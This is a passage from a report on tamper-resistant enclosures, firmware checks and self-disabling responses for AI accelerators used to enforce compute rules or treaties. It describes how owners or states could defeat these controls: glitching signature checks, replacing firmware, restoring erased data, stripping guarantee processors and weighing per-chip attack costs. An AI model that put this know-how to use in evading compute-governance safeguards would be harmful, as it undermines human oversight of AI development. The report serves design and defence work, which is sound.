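ΔT = Pt / (kA)

where P is the heat flow, t is the thickness, k is the thermal conductivity of the material, and A is the area. Suppose the face of the chip measures 16 cm² and the layer is an ordinary plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. At 1,200 watts, ΔT is 375°C, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducts 20 times better would still add about 19°C. The plastic sheets in which IBM wraps its encryption cards are therefore unsuitable for this position. Silicon or metal could carry the heat, but the designers would have to build a working sensor into it.

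If the cooling plate is inside the barrier, the heat has to leave in a fluid. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per litre for each degree it warms. If it warms by 10°C as it passes the chip, removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres a minute, and the accelerators in a full NVL72 would need about 124 litres a minute. Air carries much less heat per litre, so even if it warmed by 20°C, one accelerator would need about 50 litres a second. These flows rise in proportion to the heat the chip produces.

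Pipes and air vents leave holes in the barrier. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. A radio system would measure the foam's particular shape, so cutting or replacing it would change the reading. A similar layer might protect the openings for liquid coolant.

Another option keeps the outside coolant out of the enclosure. A closed loop of liquid inside carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger in the wall, where the heat passes through metal into a second loop outside. This looks like the neatest solution for a tray or rack, although technicians can't reach the inner loop or its seals without opening the enclosure.

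Power and data also need openings. At 50 volts, a 1,200-watt accelerator draws 24 amps, which requires much thicker conductors than those in the thin flat cable that carried both power and data to the IBM 4758. The high-speed data connections have to pass through the wall without slowing the cluster down.

### Thieves, companies and states

The security an enclosure needs depends on who might attack it. In 1991, IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and later designed the 4758 to stop all three. *Tamper Resistance* describes this classification as a bit dated, because outsiders can now rent expensive equipment and funded organisations include commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. For accelerators, Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states.

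A thief with one or two stolen accelerators is the easiest attacker to stop, because they have few chances to practise and each failed attempt ruins an expensive chip. A good mesh and an automatic response would probably protect the secrets inside. But a thief who only wants to sell the accelerator has no reason to open it, so tamper detection would not prevent the sale.

A company has more money and may own thousands of accelerators, but if it is trying to evade a domestic regulation, it has to keep the tampering secret. Petrie and Aarne expect that it would trust only a few employees with the work and could tamper only with as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. But they point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests, so a larger group can keep a secret. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for weaknesses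 in firmware and licence checks, which may be cheaper to exploit and leave no hole in the enclosure.

Ansari considers physical attacks realistic for the middle group, but only against selected devices. Nvidia designed the H100's existing security features to separate customers who share a cloud computer, and they don't protect the chip's operation from someone with physical access. Ansari also thinks a single hardened enclosure would be less exposed than the scheme that scatters thousands of licence-checking blocks across the chip, because each block would have only about 40,000 transistors, which leaves little room for defences.

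The enclosure's usefulness in a treaty depends on whether it can stop states, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that even the best current enclosures would. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Outside assessments are uncertain because manufacturers and governments rarely publish their methods. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of better protection in secret US government projects, but others can't rely much on these rumours.

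Sources disagree about whether a state could defeat the protection on thousands of chips. Ansari accepts that a state could do so on individual chips but calls it economically implausible for thousands, without giving a cost estimate. Petrie and Aarne argue that a state that openly abandoned an agreement would not need to hide, could assign thousands of specialists to the problem, and might develop a routine process for disabling the protection. Whether the process worked at scale would depend on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per device.

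Both also warn that a state might have a weakness built in during design or manufacture. Ansari considers this the more serious threat because one hidden flaw could affect an entire production run. Strengthening the mesh would not protect against an attacker who had helped design it.

Petrie and Aarne's development plan reflects these doubts by starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods. They would leave an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state to a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

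### What tampering would cost

A simple model with invented figures can show how much an alarm adds to the cost of tampering, even if some attacks succeed. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, spends $50 million on preparation, and ruins 200 accelerators while learning. Each later attempt costs $2,000, and a failed attempt triggers a response that destroys the chip.

The total cost, including the accelerators, is

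$300 million + $50 million + (9,800 × $2,000) = $369.6 million

If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the attacker gets 9,800p usable accelerators. Each costs $369.6 million / (9,800p), or about $37,700/p.

If a failed attempt did no damage, the attacker could spend the same amount on preparation and retry until all 10,000 accelerators were usable, at an average of 1/p attempts each.

| Success rate per attempt | Usable accelerators if failure destroys the chip | Cost of each | Cost of each if failure does no damage |
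|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,820 | $42,000 | $37,000 |
| 50% | 4,900 | $75,000 | $39,000 |
| 5% | 490 | $754,000 | $75,000 |

How much a destructive response raises the cost of tampering therefore depends heavily on the attacker's success rate. It adds about an eighth to the cost if the attacker nearly always succeeds, and multiplies the cost by ten if the attacker succeeds one time in twenty. Ansari's judgement that large-scale attacks are uneconomic seems right at a 5 percent success rate but doubtful at 50 percent, where a government might well pay two and a half times the normal price for chips it could not otherwise use.

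The number of accelerators that still work after the attack may matter more than the price. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. With a 50 percent success rate, the attacker would have more than twice as many accelerators as DeepSeek used, but with a 5 percent rate, less than a quarter as many, although newer accelerators would each do more work.

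The model may also overstate the cost to a state that bought its accelerators long ago. If the state has broken an agreement and can no longer use them as they are, the purchase price is already spent, and the new spending is only $69.6 million, or about $14,000 per usable accelerator at a 50 percent success rate. Attackers would probably also improve with practice, so a success rate that starts at 5 percent might rise.

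Putting more accelerators behind each barrier means an attacker loses more of them with each failed attempt. If the same 10,000 accelerators were in sealed racks of 72, the attacker would have only about 139 enclosures, too few to ruin 200 while learning. But each success would free 72 accelerators at once.

The calculation changes if the attacker wants to steal a model or a key, because one successful attempt may be enough. At a 5 percent success rate, that takes 20 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $32,000, made up of a $30,000 accelerator and $2,000 in other expenses, the expected total is $640,000 plus the cost of preparation. For a state, $640,000 is a small sum.

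## Detecting changed firmware

An attacker who can replace an accelerator's firmware does not have to cut through its enclosure, because new firmware arrives over the ordinary data connections, where no mesh or light sensor can detect it. If the firmware counts operations and stops the accelerator at a limit, a version without the counter would remove the limit. A self-disabling accelerator therefore has to check its firmware as well as its enclosure.

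Unlike a mesh, these checks need no battery, because they run at startup, when the device has power anyway. They are already common in phones, laptops and data-centre GPUs.

### Secure boot from the first instruction

In secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next piece before running it. There is no earlier firmware to check the first piece, so the manufacturer puts it in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. Engineers call this first piece a root of trust, and they call the series of checks it starts a chain of trust.

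*Hardware-Backed Security* (Samsung, 2025) describes the chain of checks in Samsung's phones. The hardware first runs a small program from ROM. This program computes a hash of the next stage, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the stage changes. It then checks that Samsung signed this hash, using Samsung's public key, which is held in one-time programmable fuses that the factory sets and nobody can reset. If the signature is valid, the next stage runs and the checking continues, up to the core of the operating system. Someone who alters a stage also changes its hash, so Samsung's signature no longer matches.

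Nobody can tamper with code in ROM, but the manufacturer can't repair it either. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the public draft of NIST SP 800-193, published in 2018, advises manufacturers to weigh this trade-off carefully. The public key involves a similar trade-off. If the device can accept a new one, the manufacturer can recover after a thief steals the old private key, but an attacker can also try to replace the public key.

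A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key approved the firmware, so that holder decides what counts as authorised.

### Rollback protection

Old firmware keeps its valid signature. Suppose version 4 of an accelerator's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner switch off the operation counter, and version 5 fixes it. The owner could reinstall version 4, and secure boot would accept it.

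Rollback protection prevents this with a minimum version number that can only go up. Samsung's phones store this number in another set of one-time fuses. Samsung sets it at first installation and raises it with later updates. If an accelerator worked the same way, installing version 5 would raise its minimum to 5. At the next start, version 4 would pass the signature check but fail the version check.

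The drawback is that a chip can't return to version 4 if version 5 is faulty. Regenscheid notes that owners sometimes recover from a bad update by going back to an earlier version, and asks only that devices prevent unauthorised rollback. A manufacturer could wait to raise the minimum version until version 5 has run for a few weeks without trouble, but attackers could still use the flaw in version 4 during that time.

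### Measured boot and sealing

A signature check cannot distinguish one approved version of firmware from another. Samsung gives this as its reason for adding measured boot, in which the phone records the hash of each component before loading it. These hashes show exactly which code a device has loaded.

Many computers keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor with special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, using a rule that Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, a set of lecture slides, describes. For firmware, the rule amounts to

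new register value = hash(old register value joined to the hash of the next component)

When start-up ends, the register holds a single fingerprint of all the code that ran, in the order in which it ran.

Sealing makes a key depend on the firmware's fingerprint, which is held in a TPM register. The TPM encrypts the key, stores it with the register's current value, and later releases it only if the register holds the same value. In an accelerator, the sealed key could decrypt the last stage of firmware, which the chip needs to do useful work.

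A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how a small change locks the key. Replace the hash in the rule with

new value = last two digits of (7 × old value + component's fingerprint)

The register starts at 0, and the chip loads three components.

| Component | Genuine fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint after tampering | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Control firmware | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
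| Operation counter | 8 | 11 | 8 | 18 |

The manufacturer seals the key to a register value of 11. If somebody changes one byte of the control firmware, its fingerprint changes from 45 to 46 and the register ends at 18. The key therefore stays locked, and the last stage of firmware stays unreadable. This happens without a sensor detecting an intrusion or a message leaving the chip. If the original byte is restored and the chip restarts, the register ends at 11 again and the key unlocks.

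The altered control firmware cannot keep its fingerprint out of the register, because the start-up code recorded it there before running the firmware. The firmware could then record a false fingerprint for the operation counter to correct the total. This is easy in the toy version, where a false fingerprint of 1 would bring the register back to 11. With a real 256-bit hash, finding a suitable value would take about as many attempts as guessing a 256-bit key.

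Legitimate firmware updates also lock the key. The security software company wolfSSL (2026) calls this expected behaviour but an operational problem. One solution is to seal the key again for the new firmware. Another is to let an administrator sign lists of acceptable register values, so that the key unlocks for any listed version. Intel demonstrates this second approach in a code sample.

Sealing can also conflict with rollback protection. If an update raises the minimum version before anyone reseals the key for the new firmware, the device won't run the old firmware, and the new firmware can't unseal the key. Unless somebody has a backup, the lock is then permanent.

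### Four outcomes of a failed check

Designers can choose what the device does when a check fails, and the choices differ a great deal in how much the owner loses.

| Outcome | What the owner can still do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The device does not start | Nothing | Any validly signed firmware that is recent enough |
| A key stays locked | Run the changed firmware without the key | The firmware to which the key is sealed, or a backup key |
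| The device restores a good copy | Everything, after an interruption | The device repairs itself |
| The keys become permanently unusable | Perhaps run the device without its old keys | Only new keys, if somebody agrees to issue them |

On most computers, Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, uses a TPM to lock its key. If the measurements have changed, Windows can't unlock the drive by itself, and the user has to enter a 48-digit recovery password. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists events that can cause this, including a firmware upgrade, a change to the program that starts Windows, and moving the drive to another computer. Before a planned upgrade, an administrator can suspend the protection and resume it afterwards, which seals the key to the new measurements. The problem is common enough that Microsoft has a support page for owners of its Surface computers, *Prompted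 for BitLocker recovery key after installing updates to Surface UEFI*.

Anyone with the recovery password can read the whole drive, whatever firmware the computer runs. If an accelerator enforced a rule against its owner, the owner could not be allowed to have such a password, just as they could not have the backup of an HSM's master key. Whoever held the password would decide whether a locked chip ever worked again.

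NIST's guide mainly covers restoring a good copy of the firmware. Under Regenscheid's draft, an attack that corrupts the running firmware must not by itself leave the device beyond repair. The device needs access to an authentic copy, either in its own protected memory or from another source. It checks the copy's signature before installing it, and should not install an old version with a known weakness. The manufacturer can make recovery automatic or have the device ask an administrator first. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* adds that the copy can be a reduced version with just enough code to fetch a full update.

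Settings are harder to restore than code because owners legitimately change them. Regenscheid warns against storing the recovery rules among the settings, since the same corruption could destroy both. A device can avoid this by trying recovery sources in a fixed order, such as its last working settings, then an earlier saved copy, then a remote copy, and finally the factory defaults.

The guide aims to keep devices running through an attack and counts a permanently disabled machine as a success for the attacker, which is nearly the opposite of a self-disabling chip's aim. The two aims are compatible as long as the restored firmware still contains the rule. An owner who deletes the operation counter then gains nothing, because the next restart restores it.

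Samsung phones with the Knox security system contain a fuse called the Knox Warranty Bit. The start-up process blows this fuse if it detects an unsigned operating-system core or finds a critical security feature disabled. The phone uses the fuse's value to decrypt keys tied to that device, so once the fuse has blown, those keys and the data they protect are permanently inaccessible, even if the owner reinstalls the official software. Samsung's *My Knox cloud services solutions don’t start* (2024) says customers can restore the blocked cloud services only by replacing the phone's circuit board.

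Samsung's documents are inconsistent about what blows the fuse. The 2024 page lists installing an older version of Android as a cause, but *Why do I see ‘Your device is not authorized to enter Knox mode’* (2023) says that going back to a previous version does not blow it. An owner of thousands of accelerators would need clearer documentation of what blows the fuse before risking an update.

A Knox phone is probably the closest device already on sale to consumers to a self-disabling accelerator. Its response to changed firmware is local, permanent and independent of any outside command. But the phone may still work after a factory reset, though without services such as Samsung Pay, much like an accelerator that has lost only its keys.

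Intel's management engine, a small separate processor with its own firmware, shows how a missing component could stop the main processor. It has been in nearly all Intel chipsets since 2008. In a support thread started by the user praisemei, whose computer kept switching itself off, an Intel forum moderator confirmed that a corrupted or defective management engine can cause a shutdown every 30 minutes. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a specification, and the moderator did not explain the mechanism or say whether Intel intended it.

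A watchdog timer resets or stops a device unless working firmware keeps restarting the countdown. Regenscheid lists such timers as a supplement to signature checks. In an accelerator, a watchdog timer could stop the computation if the owner disabled the guarantee processor, the auxiliary chip that enforces the rules.

For most firmware failures, a lock or a restored copy seems better than permanent erasure. BitLocker's list shows how often innocent events change the measurements, and a failed update that erased keys for good would be an expensive false alarm. Permanent erasure would stop an attacker from repeatedly trying altered firmware, which takes little effort, but repeated attempts don't become more likely to succeed against a sound signature check. Erasure makes more sense when physical sensors detect an attack on the check itself.

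### Firmware checks in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its GPUs check their firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, gives the most detailed public account. The researchers studied the H100's confidential-computing mode, which protects a cloud customer's data from the operator of the computer. Most of the firmware is secret, so they monitored the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100, read the public parts of Nvidia's driver, and compared the results with the company's patents.

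On boards that have a separate Microchip controller, the chain begins when that controller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor's own ROM code also checks this firmware. Nvidia's driver on the host computer then supplies two more pieces of signed firmware. The Foundation Security Processor checks the first piece, which checks the second before starting it on the processor that manages the GPU. The last link in the chain is another security processor, SEC2. The driver code suggests that in the newer Blackwell generation, SEC2 can also start the managing processor.

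The H100 therefore receives some of its most important firmware from a computer the owner controls, which is safe only while the signature checks work.

For attestation, the GPU issues a signed report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration data. Verifier software in the customer's protected part of the host computer compares these hashes with reference values from an Nvidia service and checks with another Nvidia service whether any of the GPU's certificates has been revoked. The GPU derives its signing key partly from measurements of its own firmware, so different firmware produces a different key.

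In this account, unsigned firmware does not run, but an unexpected measurement only leads the verifier to conclude that something is wrong. The customer then decides whether to use the GPU. The chip does not permanently disable itself in response to the mismatch. SEC2 can delete the current session's keys and wipe the GPU's memory during a reset, but this is routine cleaning between uses. The permanent identity key is stored in fuses, so unlike keys in an HSM, it would survive a power cut.

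An existing H100 thus seems to have much of what a local trigger needs to detect tampering, but little of what it needs to respond. The confidential-computing mode is optional, and turning it on or off requires a reset. A rule that relied on this mode would need a way to stop the owner from turning it off.

New firmware might add a tamper response to existing chips, but Petrie and Aarne point out that secure boot would block it without a manufacturer's signature. That signature would not necessarily have to come from the main chip designer, they add, because other companies make some of the components on each accelerator board. Outsiders would find the result harder to check than a purpose-built guarantee processor with a public design.

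The H100 shows how hard that checking is. Gu and colleagues read every address in the GPU's 16-megabyte range of control registers. In confidential-computing mode, all but 1,042 returned zero or an error. They could not tell whether the exposed registers are a risk, because Nvidia has not published what each register does.

### What firmware checks miss

Genuine firmware can have a flaw and still pass every check, because its signature is valid and its measurements match. In 2023, researchers at the security company Binarly found that many PCs had a flaw in the firmware code that displays the manufacturer's logo. An attacker could exploit it with a malicious picture to take control during start-up. Gu and colleagues found a subtler weakness in the H100, which they reported to Nvidia. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves some of the surrounding bookkeeping unprotected, so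 an attacker who controls the host could reorder, repeat or drop commands.

Once somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer can release a corrected version and use rollback protection to block the old one. Until then, every chip with the flawed firmware is exposed, and an attack can spread quickly because it is software. One program might unlock thousands of accelerators, so the earlier cost estimates for breaking into enclosures one at a time would not apply.

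A check at start-up also can't detect changes made later. If an attacker alters the firmware's copy in working memory after it passes every check, the measurement register still holds the old value and the key is already unlocked. Some Samsung phones have a separate system that protects the core of the operating system while the phone runs. Regenscheid requires devices to keep ordinary software from modifying critical firmware in memory, unless that firmware finishes its work before the other software starts. An accelerator may run for weeks between restarts, so it would need such protection, and perhaps repeated checks during operation.

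Finally, someone with physical access to the hardware can disturb the circuit while it checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check give the wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne warn that unsigned firmware can get through this way on chips without suitable protection. A second, independent check, such as the one by Microchip's controller on some H100 boards, should make this harder. The voltage and temperature sensors that guard against physical intrusion should also help, if they react before the false result takes effect.

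## What the chip does after an alarm

When a sensor or firmware check detects tampering, the chip could do anything from pausing briefly to destroying itself. Harsher responses leave an attacker with less to exploit, but they also do more harm if the alarm is false.

| Response | What the owner loses | Can anyone undo it? | What an attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or lock | Running time and unsaved work | Yes, with a restart or an unlocking step | The whole chip, its stored keys and the chance to try again |
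| Erase the identity key | The chip's ability to prove which device it is | Only by giving the chip a new identity | A processor that may still compute at full speed |
| Erase a key or data needed to start | All use of the chip, if no other copy exists | Only with a copy of what is missing | Intact circuits, which a copy would revive |
| Set antifuses throughout the die | The processor | Probably not at a reasonable cost | Memory, circuit board and cooling parts |
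| Apply a damaging voltage | Whatever circuits the voltage destroys | No | Any part that the voltage did not reach |
| Destroy the chip physically | The chip, and perhaps parts near it | No | Scrap |

### Pausing and locking

Some responses leave the chip running. Mao Li and colleagues at Columbia University built a circuit that detects a probe touching the wires between a processor and its memory. Moore (2024) reports in *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, that the alarm can make the processor start encrypting the traffic on those wires. Li argued that this takes less time and energy than encrypting constantly. The saving could matter for an accelerator whose memory lies outside its barrier, where constant encryption would use about 11 percent of its computing capacity. But the probe may read some data before the encryption starts, and encryption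 doesn't stop an owner who wants to escape a rule.

Microchip's PolarFire chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The buyer also chooses how the chip responds to tampering. According to Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*, the buyer's circuit receives the tamper signals and can disable the input and output pins, lock the device, reset it or erase it. The circuit can also ignore the signals and keep running. Locking the device activates every access lock and cancels any unlocks already granted, according to Microchip's *Tamper Detection and Tamper Responses*. An AI chip that enforces a rule against its owner could not leave these choices to the owner.

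The *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* for OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, sorts dozens of possible alarms into four classes. Under the suggested settings for a finished product, a serious fault in the encryption circuit shuts the chip down, while a fault in an ordinary serial port triggers no response. In a shutdown, the chip interrupts its processor, wipes its secrets, enters a state called virtual scrap and resets, in that fixed order.

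OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the chip's life-cycle controller explains that virtual scrap disables the chip's functions only until the next power cycle. The chip loses its working copies of the root keys, but it can derive them again after a restart because the root keys are stored in one-time programmable memory. OpenTitan also has a permanent scrap state, which the chip records in that memory. The processor can't run code in this state.

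A pause is suitable for a suspicious voltage dip, but it gives an attacker unlimited attempts. The IBM 4770 therefore seems a good model, since it pauses for moderate readings and erases its keys for extreme ones. Adding a pause to existing accelerators should be fairly easy, because an external controller could hold them in reset. The barrier would have to protect the connection to that controller, or an attacker could bypass the controller.

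### Erasing the identity key

Petrie and colleagues propose that a flexHEG alarm wipe the secrets on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs claims. The accelerator could still compute afterwards, but intact devices might no longer work with it.

In a scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, when accelerators form a cluster, each guarantee processor generates a temporary session key to encrypt its outgoing data. It encrypts this key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them. An accelerator that has lost its private key can't decrypt the session keys, so it can't read what the other devices send.

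Losing access to a cluster matters because training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators. A thief with a few stolen devices could not connect them to somebody else's cluster. But erasing the identity key does little to stop a state that has seized a whole data centre from opening many devices, removing the guarantee processors and connecting the accelerators to one another without encryption.

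The alarm also has to erase the session keys the device received from its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who extracted these keys could read the neighbours' transmissions or forge new ones. If a device stops responding, the others should probably replace their session keys in case an attacker copied them before the erasure.

A new guarantee processor added to an existing accelerator could store its own erasable key. The H100's built-in identity key would be harder to erase because it is stored in fuses.

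### When a lost key stops the chip

Erasing a key disables a chip only if the key unlocks something that the chip needs to run and that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. Suppose a chip needs certain data to start and stores it only in encrypted form. An attacker with another copy of the data can use it to start the chip even after the alarm has erased the key.

Encrypted firmware fails this test if every accelerator of the same model runs the same firmware, S. The manufacturer could encrypt S under a different key for each chip, so that one chip stores E(K₁, S) and the next stores E(K₂, S), but one leaked unencrypted copy of S would still replace what every chip had lost.

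The manufacturer could make a leaked copy of the firmware harder to use by designing the chip to run only firmware it has decrypted with its own key. An attacker would then have to defeat this start-up check on each chip, perhaps by disturbing the supply voltage as the chip starts. The check would then protect the accelerator more than the firmware's secrecy would.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest encrypting tuned coefficients, which are settings adjusted to the accelerator. If these differ from chip to chip, one chip's settings may be useless on another. This protection fails once an attacker has a working tuning procedure, because they could then measure each chip and work out its settings again.

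To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has 10,000 disabled accelerators worth $30,000 each and that stealing either the firmware or the tuning procedure costs $5 million.

| What the erased key unlocked | What the attacker has to do | Total cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware shared by all chips | Steal one readable copy | $5 million | $500 |
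| Settings that a tuning procedure can recover | Steal the procedure, then spend $1,000 on each chip | $15 million | $1,500 |
| Unique data that only laboratory work can recover | Spend $20,000 on each chip | $200 million | $20,000 |

Data unique to each chip help a great deal only if recovering them takes a lot of work for every chip. Random values might work better than tuning settings, because nobody could find them by measuring how the chip performs. The manufacturer would have to design the processor to give wrong results without them. If the manufacturer kept a copy of every chip's values for repairs, a thief who stole that database could revive all the chips at once.

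The data must also stay secret while the accelerator is running. Otherwise, the owner could copy the data from working memory before opening the housing and restore it after the alarm.

At least one small chip on sale already erases what it needs to operate. Microchip's *Zeroization* describes two settings for PolarFire chips, which are FPGAs. The "Like New" setting destroys the user's data and keys and returns the chip to its factory state, ready to be reprogrammed. The non-recoverable setting, which is the default, also destroys the factory's keys, data and certificates. After that, the chip will only provide a signed certificate that the erasure is complete. An accelerator could use a similar certificate to show an inspector that its secrets are gone. The PolarFire erasure is weaker evidence that an accelerator could withstand an attacker who wants the processor, since few people would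 work hard to revive an erased FPGA when they could buy another.

This response is hard to retrofit because owners of existing accelerators already have working firmware. The manufacturer would have to release an encrypted version and use rollback protection to block every earlier one. The accelerator would also need a place to store an erasable key.

### Antifuses throughout the die

An antifuse is a circuit element that doesn't conduct until a high voltage makes it permanently conductive. Modern chips can use antifuses as memory cells that the factory writes once. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading thousands or millions of them across an accelerator and designing the processor to work only while they are in a particular configuration. The alarm would change that configuration by setting many of them at once, and reloading the firmware would not make the processor work again.

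How the antifuses connect to the processor probably matters as much as how many there are. If one circuit reads a million antifuses and sends a single stop signal, an attacker can attack just that circuit. But if each antifuse directly interferes with a different part of the processor, the attacker has to repair the antifuses one by one.

Suppose a laboratory needs ten minutes to find and disconnect one antifuse with a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut microscopic wires. Disconnecting a thousand would take about a week of continuous work. Disconnecting a million would take 19 years, which would hardly be practical for one chip, even for a state.

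But an attacker may not have to repair all the damage. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have 192 processing blocks of the same type, according to Petrie and Aarne. If the antifuses disabled each block separately, an attacker could repair a few blocks and have a working but slower accelerator. To prevent this, the designers would need to put many antifuses in circuits that all the blocks depend on.

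Petrie and Aarne call this approach highly effective, but they report no tests of it. The closest feature in a product is probably the Knox fuse in Samsung's phones, which locks some keys but leaves the processor working. Antifuses also can't be added to existing chips, because the manufacturer has to design them in. They seem the best long-term choice for enforcing a rule against a hostile owner, if a prototype confirms that they work.

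### Damaging voltages and the self-destroying PUF

For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest large capacitors that charge during normal operation. After an alarm, the capacitors would discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage the circuits can't withstand. The main die would not have to change.

The energy required may be modest. A capacitor stores energy E = ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V is its voltage. A 0.01-farad capacitor charged to 50 volts holds 12.5 joules, about as much as a 1,200-watt accelerator uses in a hundredth of a second.

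Getting a high voltage to the transistors is harder, because an accelerator has its own capacitors to keep its supply steady. Connecting two charged capacitors gives a shared voltage of

V = (C₁V₁ + C₂V₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose the accelerator's smoothing capacitors total 0.09 farads at 1 volt. Connecting the 0.01-farad capacitor would raise the supply to 5.9 volts. A capacitor a tenth as large would raise it to only about 1.5 volts, which might not cause lasting damage. A running chip draws current, which would lower both voltages. The manufacturer would therefore have to match the capacitor to each type of circuit board and test the result.

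The best evidence for voltage damage in a modern chip comes from a much smaller circuit, a physical unclonable function (PUF) that can destroy itself. Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell, presented it in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction and 3.48×10⁻⁵ Bit Error Rate* (2024). Hunt-Schroeder was responding to reports that researchers had cloned another common type of PUF with an electron microscope.

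To destroy the PUF, the system raises the voltage on the lines that supply the circuits generating the key's bits. According to Moore, the increased current pushes metal atoms out of place in very narrow wires, leaving gaps that break the connection. The voltage also breaks down the thin insulation inside the transistors, causing short circuits. The transistors normally run at less than 1 volt, but the self-destruct method applies 2.5 volts.

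The demonstration, on a 3-nanometre test chip, destroyed the circuits that produce the secret key, not a whole processor. News coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*, for example, described chips "like CPUs" that self-destruct. In Marvell's *Self destructing encryption keys and static and dynamic entropy in one chip*, Hunt-Schroeder says that "the keys self-destruct". He told the newspaper Seven Days that the damage is physical but produces no cloud of smoke.

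Destroying this PUF would have the same effect on an accelerator as erasing a stored key. In the same Marvell post, Hunt-Schroeder describes a different PUF that can replace a compromised key with a new one, so the customer can keep using the chip.

*Tamper-sensitive pre-formed ReRAM-based PUFs* (Wilson and Cambou, 2022) reports an experimental validation of a self-destroy mode in a PUF made from resistive memory, which stores data as differences in electrical resistance. Both experiments support the idea that a local sensor could trigger the destruction of a secret. They are much weaker evidence that an accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors, could be disabled this way, because a short circuit in one area could divert the current and leave another area undamaged.

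### Physical destruction and the state of development

Petrie and Aarne also list a more experimental response, using intense heat to destroy critical parts of the chip. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Sencan (2025) reported destroying GPUs with commercial explosives, which raises safety and transport problems. Physical destruction seems hard to justify in a building where technicians work, particularly if antifuses or a damaging voltage could disable the processor instead.

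| Response | Can it be retrofitted? | Power it needs | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or lock | Yes, with an external controller | Normal supply | In products |
| Erase the identity key | Yes, if the key is in an added module | A small battery for the sensors and key memory | In products such as IBM's encryption cards |
| Erase a key or data needed to start | Only with new firmware and somewhere to keep an erasable key | A small battery, or none with a PUF | In encryption cards and FPGAs, but only proposed for accelerators |
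| Set antifuses throughout the die | No | A stored supply at high voltage | On paper, although single antifuses are common |
| Apply a damaging voltage | Yes | Charged capacitors, with a battery to keep them charged | Prototype for a PUF, on paper for a whole accelerator |
| Destroy the chip physically | Possibly | A battery for the sensors and trigger | Experiments on GPUs |

The tamper responses in existing products protect secrets or small chips. None has had to stop a determined owner from using a valuable processor.

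### Finishing in time

A response has to finish before the attacker cuts its power or disconnects its trigger. If the alarm has enough energy, the condition is

detection time + response time < time the attacker needs

If the trigger's wiring is 5 mm behind a mesh and a cutting tool advances at 10 mm a second, the attacker reaches the wiring half a second after breaking the mesh. A circuit that detects the break in one millisecond and erases a key in another would finish well before then. A radio system that takes 2.5 seconds per measurement would be too slow, as would a PUF that takes several seconds to recheck the wall.

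An electrical attack can be much faster than cutting into a chip, so the chip may need to respond without waiting for software. OpenTitan's suggested settings allow ten clock cycles for wiping secrets and another ten for virtual scrap before the reset. At an assumed 100 million cycles a second, each step takes a tenth of a microsecond.

Setting a million antifuses would take longer because of the current they draw. Suppose each one needs a milliampere at 5 volts for 10 microseconds. The total energy is only 0.05 joules, but setting them all at once would require 1,000 amps. Setting them in batches of 1,000 would reduce the current to 1 amp and take 10 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to beat the cutting tool. But an attacker who disconnected the power halfway through would leave half of them unset, so the chip should erase the keys first, and then set the antifuses in the most important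 circuits before the rest.

Before a Microchip PolarFire chip erases anything, it records in permanent memory that an erasure is in progress. If the power fails, the chip finds this record at the next start and resumes the erasure. OpenTitan uses the same order to limit guesses at the secret codes that unlock restricted states. It counts each attempt before checking the code, so an attacker can't avoid the count by cutting the power.

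A chip could finish an interrupted response the next time it starts. This would work well for disabling an accelerator, since an attacker can't use it without turning it on. The alarm could record the tampering with very little energy, and the antifuses could draw power from the attacker's supply when the accelerator restarted. This would work only if the attacker had not replaced the circuit that checks the record. The approach is less suitable for protecting secrets, because an attacker might never start the chip and instead read a half-erased memory with laboratory equipment.

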